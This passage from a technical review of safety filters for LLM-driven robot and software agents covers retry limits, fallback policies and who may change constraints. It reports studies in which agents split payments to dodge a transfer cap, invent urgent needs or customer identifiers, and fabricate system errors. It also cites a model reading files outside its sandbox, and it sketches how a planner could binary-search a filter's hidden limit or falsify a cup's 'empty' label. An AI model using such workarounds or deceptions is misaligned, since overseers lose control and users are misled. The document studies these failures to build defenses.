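Changing the record is sometimes correct. If somebody has drunk the water and the software still lists the cup as full, the planner should update the record, and the robot may then carry the cup anywhere. A planner working around the filter would make the same edit while the cup was still full, so the developer has to check the cup itself. A force sensor in the robot's wrist could detect a quarter of a litre of water, which weighs 250 grams.

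### Applying the tests

Developers applying the harm test learn more by measuring exposure to the hazard, such as how long a full cup spends within half a metre of the laptop, than by waiting for accidents. If each trip straight over the laptop has a 0.5% chance of a spill, the robot would have to make 139 trips to have an even chance of spilling at least once, and about 600 for a 95% chance. The exposure measurement should come from sensors whose readings the planner cannot change.

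People cannot review every plan against the purpose test. Software developers have tried using a language model instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a model that checks whether the user authorised each of a coding agent's riskier actions. Anthropic tested the model on 52 real actions that went further than the user wanted, and it missed 17% of them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as having the user's consent.

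Anthropic's judge reads the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot talk it into approving something. A judge for a robot could likewise use only the person's instructions, the robot's movements and the sensor data, without counting the planner's assurance that the cup is empty as evidence.

The two tests can disagree. Moving the laptop to a shelf keeps it dry, but its owner may not want a robot to pick it up. Another owner may not mind water near a laptop that is already broken. The purpose test should settle such cases because it follows from the definition. The harm test is most useful for finding runs that someone should review.

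### Why a filter that works correctly still leaves gaps

A filter can satisfy its constraint at every moment and still fail to protect the laptop. Its guarantee covers only the quantities in the constraint, as the software records them. A dry laptop requires three further conditions:

- The constraint covers every way in which the robot could bring water to the laptop. The jug breaks this condition because the rule mentions only cups.
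- The records are true. The false "empty" label breaks this one.
- Every relevant action passes through the filter.

Sankar and colleagues set similar conditions on the proof for their tool-call monitor. The proof holds if the monitor's information matches the system's real state and every consequential call goes through the monitor. They therefore take facts such as a customer's approval from a trusted record, so an agent gains nothing by writing that the customer has agreed.

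The last condition failed in the medical evacuation system of Kekatos and colleagues, though their rules were not at fault. An audit found three tools that could put a casualty's record somewhere new without triggering the check on places. The researchers discovered the problem through a review of equivalent tools, a test that changed the order of steps, and a live agent run that happened to use the unprotected order. They describe the live run as an accident, so an agent can carry out a workaround without looking for one. They then wrote a test that tries to put a record somewhere forbidden with each tool able to place one, and requires a refusal every time.

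A robot developer could do the same for the known ways of moving water, such as a cup in the hand, a jug or a tray. But no such test would cover everything, because a robot can push, tilt, stack and pour, while a software agent has a finite list of tools.

### The dispute over detailed reasons

One argument against detailed refusal messages is that they help a planner find the edge of a constraint. A planner that receives "keep full cups at least 0.20 metres from the laptop" can plan for 0.21. It also learns that the rule depends on whether the cup is full, so it could try to get around the rule by changing the record of the cup's state. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) raises a related concern about customer-service agents. An honest explanation of why an agent cannot help may reveal its internal rules, and an attacker could also reconstruct those rules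 from the pattern of refusals. The paper leaves the study of such attacks to future work.

The reply is that a vague refusal leaves the planner guessing. The tool-using agents of Sankar and colleagues repeated a refused call more often after a bare refusal than after an explained one. Withholding the number also does little to hide it from a planner that searches systematically. Suppose the planner knows only that the limit lies between zero and one metre, and the filter accepts or refuses each distance it proposes. By always trying the middle of the remaining range, the planner halves that range with each answer. After seven answers the range is

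1 m / 2⁷ ≈ 0.8 cm

At 4.4 seconds per command, that takes about half a minute. Vagueness therefore causes the longest delays for a planner that would have kept its distance anyway, because the planner has to find a permitted route by trial and error.

The measurements so far do not settle the dispute. Sankar and colleagues found a slightly higher rate of flagged violations when they gave reasons, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Kekatos and colleagues tested whether sending the reasons for a refusal helped an attacker to replan. They found no effect, but warn that their sample was too small to rule one out.

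One request in the MENTOR experiments shows how both arguments can be right. A user asks for business class on a 90-minute flight. The travel manual allows this on flights of under six hours only for an urgent business need, and the user has not mentioned one. When the agent had no guard, the booking tool rejected the request and named the missing condition. Anand and colleagues report, without giving a rate, that agents often responded by inventing an urgent need. AgentSpec, a guard that suggested no alternative, blocked the request in 13 of 20 runs, and in five runs the agent never booked a flight.

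In one run, the agent invented an urgent need even though MENTOR had suggested an economy seat. MENTOR blocked the booking because the user had not stated an urgent need. DynaGuard's judge caught the invented reason in ten runs but missed it in two.

The risk of giving a detailed reason therefore depends largely on whether the planner can supply the missing fact itself. An agent can write "urgent" whether or not it is true, so a guard that names this condition also has to check it against something the agent cannot edit. If the filter measures the distance between a cup and a laptop with its own sensors, the planner cannot change that measurement by writing a different number.

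A designer could also use the message to request a larger distance than the filter enforces, such as keeping the water half a metre from the laptop when the filter's minimum is 0.20 metres. The planner could still pass at 0.21 metres, but the log would show that it had ignored the request. But the planner might give up if the only free route passes at 0.30 metres, even though the owner would have accepted that distance.

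### Attempted violations when agents have tools

Evidence on how often language models get round rules comes mainly from software agents. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) tested whether models that refuse a request in conversation also refuse it when they can carry it out. Their simulated bank limited each transfer to $1,000 and explicitly prohibited splitting a larger payment to get round it.

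Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B each handled five kinds of request, 50 of each kind, under three conditions: without tools, with a transfer tool that recorded violations but allowed them, and with a transfer tool that blocked them. The requests were ordinary business requests and did not tell the models to evade the rules. The table gives the share of runs with tools in which the model attempted or completed a prohibited transfer.

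| Kind of request | Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63% | 0% |
| Described as an internal adjustment | 85% | 76% |
| Requiring arithmetic | 82% | 57% |
| Claiming administrative authority | 44% | 26% |
| Describing an emergency | 12% | 18% |

Without tools, Llama never gave advice that broke the policy. Mistral did so in 2% of the requests that claimed authority and in 18% of those that required arithmetic or described an emergency, although the paper's abstract describes both models as perfectly compliant in text. Comparing advice with action is not quite fair, because a model without tools cannot attempt a transfer. Llama's result is still striking, because it refused in conversation but broke the limit in most plain requests when it had tools. Both models are old, and the researchers designed the requests as stress tests, so these rates do not show how current models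 behave in ordinary use.

Yu and colleagues also argue that guardrails hide bad behaviour. For requests requiring arithmetic, Llama attempted violations in 82% of runs but completed them in only 41%. A simpler explanation is that the gap reflects how many runs had blocking switched on. The 100 runs appear to combine 50 in which the tool allowed violations and 50 in which it blocked them. If Llama attempted a violation in 41 runs of each half, it would have attempted 82 and completed 41. The advice to count blocked attempts as well as completed harm is sound either way.

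In one clear workaround from the study, a user wanted to move $2,000, and the model announced that it would make two transfers of $1,000 each. Each transfer was within the limit, but together they broke the rule against splitting and defeated the limit's purpose. A filter that checked only the size of each transfer would have allowed both. Yu and colleagues mention several such cases but do not report how often they occurred.

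The agents received the same observations whether or not the tool blocked a transfer. The study therefore measures what models try when they know a rule, not how they respond to a refusal.

### Invented obstacles when no permitted answer is left

A planner can also get around a constraint through what it tells people. Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo use the term "constraint-evasive fabrication" for cases where an agent claims that an invented outside obstacle, such as a system fault, prevents it from helping. They first noticed this when a GPT-4o banking agent responded to a user's threat with fake error messages, then resumed normal service once the user backed down.

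In their controlled experiments, GPT-4o played a bank employee and a second language model played an increasingly frustrated customer. Fixed software blocked the step the customer needed, such as opening a billing page. The researchers then changed GPT-4o's instructions to remove, one at a time, its honest ways out of the conversation, such as stepping out of its role, blaming bank policy or taking back an earlier claim.

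| Honest ways out | Turns | Turns with a fabrication |
|---|---|---|
| All open | 360 | 0 |
| No data to share, no stepping out of role | 240 | 14 |
| All closed | 240 | 71 |

The last two rows come from eight sessions of 60 turns each. Six sessions contained at least one fabrication, and the worst contained 30.

The researchers call the behaviour spontaneous, but their prompts encouraged it. Early in the series they gave the agent permission to offer plausible explanations and hinted at excuses of this kind, and the prompts for the final stage included examples. Despite the permission and hints, the model did not fabricate anything while honest answers remained available. In a further test across five bank departments, the compliance officer was the only agent that did not fabricate at the middle stage. Its formal style allowed it to answer that it was not authorised to comment, and having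 this acceptable way to decline seems to have been enough to prevent fabrication.

Correcting the agent worked only early on. It used the true billing data when the researchers supplied it at turn 5, before any fabrication, but ignored the data when they supplied it at turn 15, after three fabrications. They ran each of the six conditions in this test only once, so the pattern needs confirmation.

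These results cover one old model, but newer models may have the same problem. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models and more often follows system-prompt instructions to lie.

Instructions could put similar pressure on a home robot's planner if they required it to finish every task, never mention its safety rules and never hand a task back. The planner might then falsely report a gripper fault, and the person would not know that moving the laptop would help. The designer can avoid this by allowing the planner to answer, "I can't carry water past the laptop." Rodríguez and colleagues also suggest comparing an agent's claims with the state of the system. On a robot, software could check a reported gripper fault against the gripper's log.

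### Misunderstanding, careless persistence and deliberate evasion

The same workaround can have different causes. A planner may misunderstand the rule or the scene, for example by assuming that a "cup" rule does not apply to a jug. It may carelessly try any plan that would finish the task, without considering why the filter blocked the last one. Or it may deliberately choose a plan because it recognises that the filter will not detect the harm.

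Anthropic makes similar distinctions for its coding agent. It separates honest mistakes, overeager behaviour (in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised), instructions planted by an attacker, and a model pursuing its own goals. The company tuned its judge mainly to honest mistakes and overeager behaviour, because it had seen examples of both in internal testing.

Researchers can tell these causes apart only by experiment. If a clearer explanation of the rule and its purpose stops the workaround, misunderstanding was the likely cause. If the workaround continues, they can vary whether the planner has reason to expect oversight. A careless planner should behave the same either way, while one that evades the rule deliberately may use the workaround more when it expects no oversight. This second test is not conclusive, because a planner may deliberately evade a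 rule even when it expects to be checked.

*AgentLTL* (2026), a framework for testing whether agents follow procedures, has a setting that blocks a forbidden call with a warning but allows the identical call if the agent repeats it. The warning gives an agent that had simply made a mistake a chance to change course. Repeating the call suggests persistence, although an agent might also take the warning for a request to confirm, like the dialogue boxes that ask users whether they are sure.

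In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026), an agent has to check the free disk space on a server that displays a notice denying access. The login works and the task is harmless, so the notice is the only reason for the agent to stop. Some runs omit the notice, and in some the owner has authorised the check. These runs help to distinguish an agent that disregards the notice from one that believes it does not apply. The researchers classify each run by the agent's response and apparent intent, because the number of commands alone can mislead.

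The evidence described earlier separates the causes only in part:

- Llama's refusals without tools suggest that it could apply the transfer limit, so ignorance of the rule is an unlikely explanation for its violations in plain requests. When a user described the transfer as an internal adjustment, the model may have thought that the limit did not apply. It announced the split payment openly, so that case shows no attempt at concealment.
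- The agents that invented an urgent business need had just received the condition in words. They may have been deceiving the booking tool on purpose, or they may have filled in a missing detail with something plausible, as language models often do. Their actions do not show which.
- GPT-4o's fabrications continued after it had received the correct data, which counts against a simple lack of information. But the prompts had encouraged excuses, so some of the behaviour may have been obedience.

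Developers' own reports add evidence from newer models. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, found that when a reviewer model refuses an action by Codex inside OpenAI and explains why, Codex carries on and finds an acceptable solution in more than half of cases. They do not explain how they judged what was acceptable. They monitor for attempts to game the reviewer but do not report how often these occur, so readers cannot tell how many of the solutions were compliant plans and how many were undetected workarounds.

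Anthropic's Mythos 5 model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Anthropic's interpretability analysis, which examined the model's internal activity, indicates that the model is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. This is evidence against pure misunderstanding, but it does not establish that the model wanted to escape oversight, since a planner can knowingly break a rule and care only about finishing the task.

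While monitoring Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found problematic actions of this kind in fewer than 0.01% of completions and judged that they served the user's task, not an independent goal. It found no long-term evasion of oversight. However, an external tester saw the model exploit a weakness in its sandbox to read files outside it, which Anthropic rates as a low-severity incident.

A model's written reasoning could help to show why it chose a plan, but this evidence may be getting weaker. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that observers are less able to detect misbehaviour from sources such as its reasoning. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in OpenAI's tests, Astra was more likely than Sol to respect restrictions and stay within its authorised scope. Workarounds may therefore become rarer but harder to explain when they occur.

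Which fix will last depends on why the planner got around the filter. A clearer message can correct a misunderstanding, and an instruction to stop and ask may restrain a careless planner. If the evasion was deliberate, the developer needs to remove the planner's access to whatever it used. Even when the cause is unclear from the evidence, the developer can still fix the weakness in the filter, for example by having it check the cup's weight instead of trusting the label.

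## Limiting retries, repairing plans and deciding when to stop

Even after a clear report, a planner can propose another step that the filter blocks. The surrounding software therefore needs a limit on attempts and a safe action for the robot to take when the planner reaches that limit. It may also need another component to repair the plan, or a person to change the rule that blocked it.

### What a retry limit does

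Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability in LLM-Integrated Robotic Systems*, set a limit of three retries for GPT-4o as it steered a small wheeled robot towards a red can, mostly in simulation. GPT-4o could tell the robot to move, turn or stop. Before a move of distance d, a rule monitor checked the laser scanner's reading l(θ) at every angle θ close to the robot's heading:

l(θ) − |d| ≥ safety distance

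If the move failed this check, the software asked GPT-4o for another command and included the earlier failures in the prompt. After three failed retries, it marked the mission as failed.

The count starts again with each new command, and the monitor accepts every turn. A planner that alternated between left and right turns would therefore never reach the limit, though a separate time limit of 100 seconds, enough for about 15 to 25 decisions, would end the run. As printed, the algorithm also gives each retry the same camera and laser images as the first attempt, so the planner may respond to an obstacle that has already moved.

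The results do not show whether the retries helped. Zhang and colleagues report a 325% improvement when an attacker inserted malicious instructions, but this figure averages relative changes in measures as different as tokens used and attacks detected. The system they compared against also had no monitor, memory or security instructions.

*Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes GuardianAgentBench, a set of 580 office and customer-service scenarios, and a guard that limits an agent's retries. The guard uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 to run three checks, for wrong arguments, skipped tools and unnecessary calls. If a check fails, the agent receives an explanation and may try again twice. If both retries fail, the guard blocks the call permanently and alerts a person, who receives the full history and all the guard's feedback.

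With Claude Opus 4.5 as the agent, the guard turned 30 of 151 failed scenarios into successes (19.9%) and wrongly blocked two of the 429 that had succeeded without it (0.5%). The same Claude Sonnet model wrote the scenarios, judged the runs and powered the guard, which may have biased the results in the guard's favour. Naik and colleagues do not report how many runs ended in an alert, or whether people then resolved the problem.

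A limit ends the loop, but does not improve the plans the planner makes within it. Suppose the filter refuses each proposal with probability p, independently of the others, and a share q of the plans it accepts are workarounds. With at most n attempts,

P(the robot carries out a workaround) = q(1 − pⁿ)

If p is 0.9 and q is 0.2, this probability is 2% with one attempt, 6.9% with four and 20% with no limit. An accepted plan has a 20% chance of being a workaround on any attempt, so the limit lowers the total risk only by leaving tasks unfinished. With four attempts, about two thirds of tasks end without an accepted plan.

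Later attempts may also be worse than earlier ones. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, suggests that a history full of refusals may be unlike anything in the model's training data, so that each error makes the next more likely. This is a hypothesis that none of the surveyed studies tested.

### Stopping safely

Zhang and colleagues treat turning and stopping as inherently safe. This is reasonable for a slow, compact robot, but a robot holding a long tray sweeps the tray sideways when it turns, and one holding a full cup can spill it by stopping too fast.

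When a cup slows down at a rate a, the water's surface tilts by an angle whose tangent is a/g, where g is 9.8 metres per second squared. In a cup eight centimetres across, the water rises at the front by about 4 × a/g centimetres. The figures below are for a hand moving at 0.4 metres per second.

| Time taken to stop | Distance travelled | Rise of the water at the rim |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 2 cm | 1.6 cm |
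| 0.5 seconds | 10 cm | 0.3 cm |

Real water also sloshes, so the peaks would be higher. If the water sits a centimetre below the rim, the fast stop would spill some and the slow one probably would not. The slow stop needs ten centimetres of free space, so the filter has to intervene earlier when the cup is full.

Refusing to act can cause a car to crash. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues simulated a car that travelled at a constant 10 metres per second among obstacles and could only steer. They tested a guard that stopped the simulation when it detected danger. This guard had the lowest crash rate of those they compared, but only because the simulation ended before each crash. The car reached its goal no more often than it did without the guard.

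Alerting a person doesn't make a moving robot safe either. In another of their simulations, a language model played the driver and the guard could only give advice. The researchers gave the guard the correct steering action and had it word the message. With a driver that responded only to urgent-sounding advice, failures fell only from 67.8% to 57.1%. A robot should therefore reach a safe state before it hands over to a person, for example by setting the cup down well away from the laptop.

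### Who repairs the plan

The planner is the obvious component to repair its own plan because it has the user's instruction. However, it may fail to find a permitted plan or may find a way around the safety filter, so every new plan needs checking.

A solver could edit the plan instead. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, which takes this approach and is designed mainly to resist malicious instructions. Its designer writes general rules such as "do not physically harm anyone". A separate language model reads these rules, a description of the robot and a map of the objects and regions around it. The model then writes temporal-logic constraints for the current scene, such as "never go to person 1". Software translates the planner's proposed plan into the same logic and runs it through an automaton built from the constraints.

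Ravichandran and colleagues state that RoboGuard produces a safe plan that follows the user's preferences as closely as possible. But their printed algorithm returns the proposed plan if the automaton accepts it, and otherwise returns only the safety constraints. If the plan is to inspect a desk and then drive to a person the robot must avoid, a minimal edit would keep the inspection and remove the drive. The algorithm would instead return the constraint "never go to person 1", which doesn't mention the desk and which the robot could satisfy by doing nothing.

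In simulated runs with GPT-4o as the planner, specially written attack prompts produced unsafe plans 92.3% of the time without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. In 35 attempts on a real wheeled robot, the rate fell from 100% to zero. The robot also completed all ten harmless tasks with RoboGuard running. However, the harmful prompts asked for harm outright and the harmless ones needed no repair, so the experiments don't test whether RoboGuard can remove one unsafe step and keep the rest of a useful plan.

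A fallback policy replaces the planner's action immediately, without asking for a new plan. ReGuard, the guard that Pandya and colleagues propose, trains a danger monitor and a fallback policy together. Let ℓ be the distance to failure, such as the gap between the car and the nearest obstacle. The value of a state is

V = max over policies of (min over time of ℓ)

V is the smallest gap that will occur if the car steers as well as possible from now on. If V is negative, the car cannot avoid a crash. The monitor estimates the same quantity for each action the agent proposes. If the estimate is positive, the car follows the agent's action. Otherwise, the fallback policy steers.

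Pandya and colleagues fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter language model to do both jobs from text descriptions of the scene. The table shows the results when each policy steered the car throughout.

| Policy | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Similar training, using true positions | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| Trained on a language model's ratings of single actions | 44.4% | 55.6% |

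When the guards only stepped in to correct another agent, ReGuard again gave the highest success rates. A fallback policy almost as good as the one given true positions hardly improved success when paired with a monitor that looked only one step ahead, because the monitor raised the alarm too late to steer away. ReGuard's monitor underestimated risk in a different way, identifying only 56% of the actions from which its fallback policy could not recover.

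The fallback policy preserves little of what the user wanted. In a shopping test, ReGuard had to bring a cart of seven items, worth $469.89, below a $50 budget by removing at most five. It left two items worth $40.94 in total, but two others worth $48.47 would also have met the budget. ReGuard measured safety as the budget minus the total, which did not favour the items the user needed most. In the cup example, a fallback policy could keep the water away from the laptop or set the cup down, but it would not bring the water to the person some other way.

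A robot can use all of these methods at different moments. The fallback policy acts within milliseconds to make the robot safe. The planner then searches for another way to do the task, and a solver can adjust details such as the distance from an obstacle.

### Plans that continue towards the goal

Dantas and colleagues found that when an enforcement system detects a violation, it usually blocks the action, logs it or ends the task. None of the systems they surveyed generated a new sequence of steps that satisfied the constraints and continued towards the goal.

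The closest system was Agent-C, which replaces a single action. As the model writes a tool call, a solver blocks any wording that would break a rule, so the model has to write a permitted call. With GPT-5, the share of runs that followed the rules rose from 83.7% to 100%, and task success rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. MENTOR and LEANGUARD, from earlier sections, are also limited to one call at a time. MENTOR names the next permitted call, and LEANGUARD searches for a proved edit to the refused call.

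The survey also describes a study of blocking alone in customer-service tasks. The guard stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When the guard blocked the proper route, the agents often made up customer identifiers to get past the identity check.

Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence as very low because it comes from one study with two fairly small models. Small models may fail many of these tasks anyway, so the 5% does not measure how much harm the blocking did. The survey is also not exhaustive, as its authors later found ten eligible studies that the original search had missed.

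The gap is mainly in what happens after a task starts. A checker can already test a complete plan and send it back for repair before any robot moves, as Lim and colleagues did for assembly robots. A home robot could do the same after a refusal. For the cup, the planner would have to submit the whole sequence (move the laptop to the shelf, return for the cup, carry it across, set it down by the lamp), and the checker would test every step, starting from the robot's current position. The result would still depend on the map being accurate and nobody moving the laptop back.

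### Who may change the constraint

Sometimes the constraint is wrong, and no plan will help until someone changes it. For example, the constraint may protect a laptop that is actually a toy or that its owner has taken away. But the planner's request alone should not be enough to change a constraint, because a planner that can relax the rules that block it can bypass the safety filter.

The risk is greatest in systems that create constraints from ordinary language. In Feng and colleagues' mobile robot, GPT-4o turns an instruction into a short record of the constraint type, the object, a buffer distance and speed limits. It produced a correct record in 52 of 60 attempts and asked the user for clarification in the other eight. Asking about a vague instruction is sensible as long as the user answers, but a blocked planner given the same question could choose the interpretation that lets its plan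 through.

One protection is to let language add constraints but never remove them. Santos and colleagues update the forbidden region as

new region = old region ∪ region named in the instruction

Adding a rule can only enlarge the forbidden region. Feng and colleagues combine their active constraints in the same way, so if somebody adds a rule to stay 5 centimetres from the laptop, an existing 20-centimetre rule still applies. However, their list of constraints has a maximum length, and they do not explain what happens when it is full. If the software dropped the oldest rule, a planner that could add rules could push out the one that had blocked it.

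If a rule only allows forbidden areas to be added, an area marked by mistake stays forbidden. When Feng and colleagues tested their filter with the perception method of Santos and colleagues, 45% of 20 runs with no-go zones timed out because the method had marked too large an area as forbidden. With Feng and colleagues' own perception method, 5% did. Further instructions could not have shrunk the area, so someone needs another way to correct it.

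RoboGuard bases its constraints on the designer's rules and a map that the robot's sensors update. The planner cannot edit the rules, and the model that writes the constraints doesn't receive the user's request, so a malicious user cannot manipulate it directly. The constraints change as the map does. In one trial, the user told the robot to find a person and collide with them. RoboGuard let the robot explore while the map showed nobody, then blocked the approach once a person appeared on it. This protection depends on the map, so if the planner could delete the person from it, the constraint would disappear too.

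For the dining table, a designer could assign permissions as follows.

| Information | Who or what may change it |
|---|---|
| Whether the cup is full | Force sensor in the wrist |
| Where the laptop is | Cameras and mapping software |
| The minimum distance from the laptop | The owner, through a channel the planner cannot use |
| A temporary exception | The owner, for one trip |
| Number of attempts and refused plans | The software that runs the loop |
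| The proposed plan | The planner |

The planner can still request a change and give its reasons. The software should show the owner the sensor readings next to the request, so the owner doesn't have to rely on the planner's description. Kekatos and colleagues had to add a similar protection after finding that their evacuation agent could approve its own requests.

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, put all of these controls in a separate layer. This layer contains the rules, monitors the robot as it acts, manages recovery and lets a person take over. Developers can inspect the rules and change them for each setting without changing the planner. For example, they can require approval near people for an action that is allowed in simulation.

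In 1,000 simulated trials, this layer stopped 96.2% of unauthorised actions. When conditions changed during a task, it reduced the share of runs that continued unsafely from 100% to 22.2%, and 90.7% of recoveries succeeded. It detected 61.3% of the problems that arose during execution, while a baseline modelled on RoboGuard detected none, though the baseline was about as good at stopping actions in advance. The filter therefore has to keep running after a new plan passes its checks, and the robot still needs a backup for the problems that monitoring misses.

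### The complete loop

The procedure below combines these decisions. It runs when a rule monitor rejects a step or when a motion filter leaves the robot stuck. The motion filter and the backup controller keep running throughout, including while the planner generates its reply. The attempt count covers the whole task, so a harmless step between attempts does not reset it.

```
# Set once, when the task starts
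tries = 0
refused = empty list

HANDLE_INTERVENTION(task, step, constraint):

    # Make it safe to wait
    if the robot cannot wait safely where it is:
        follow the backup motion to a safe waiting position
        if the robot cannot reach one:
            let the backup controller reduce the danger and stop
            alert a person
            return SAFE STOP

    add step and constraint to refused

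    # Look for a new plan
    while tries < 3 and the robot can still wait safely:
        tries = tries + 1
        scene = new sensor readings
        reply = ask planner(task, scene, constraint, refused),
                with a time limit

        if there is no reply, or the reply is "I can't do this":
            leave the loop

        if the reply asks for a change to the constraint:
            show a person the request and the sensor readings
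            if an authorised person approves in time:
                update the constraint and record who approved it
            else:
                add the request to refused
            continue with the next attempt

        scene = new sensor readings
        if every step of the reply satisfies the constraints
           and the plan is no more likely to cause harm than stopping:
            return NEW PLAN      # the filter stays on

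        add the reply and the reason for refusal to refused

    # Hand over
    set down any load in a place the sensors show is clear
    if that is not possible:
        hold still or follow the backup motion
        alert a person
        return SAFE STOP
    send a person the task, the refused plans, the reasons
        and the robot's current state
    return HANDOVER
```

After the first refusal at the dining table, the robot moves its hand back to the left end, away from the laptop. The planner proposes going along the front edge, but new camera images show somebody's arm resting there, so the route fails its check. The planner then asks to pass 5 centimetres from the laptop, and the owner says no. On its last attempt, it proposes waiting for the arm to move and then using the front edge. If the arm moves while the robot can still wait safely, the route passes its check and the robot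 puts the water by the lamp for the owner. Otherwise, the robot sets the cup down at the left end and tells the owner that it can't get the water past the laptop.
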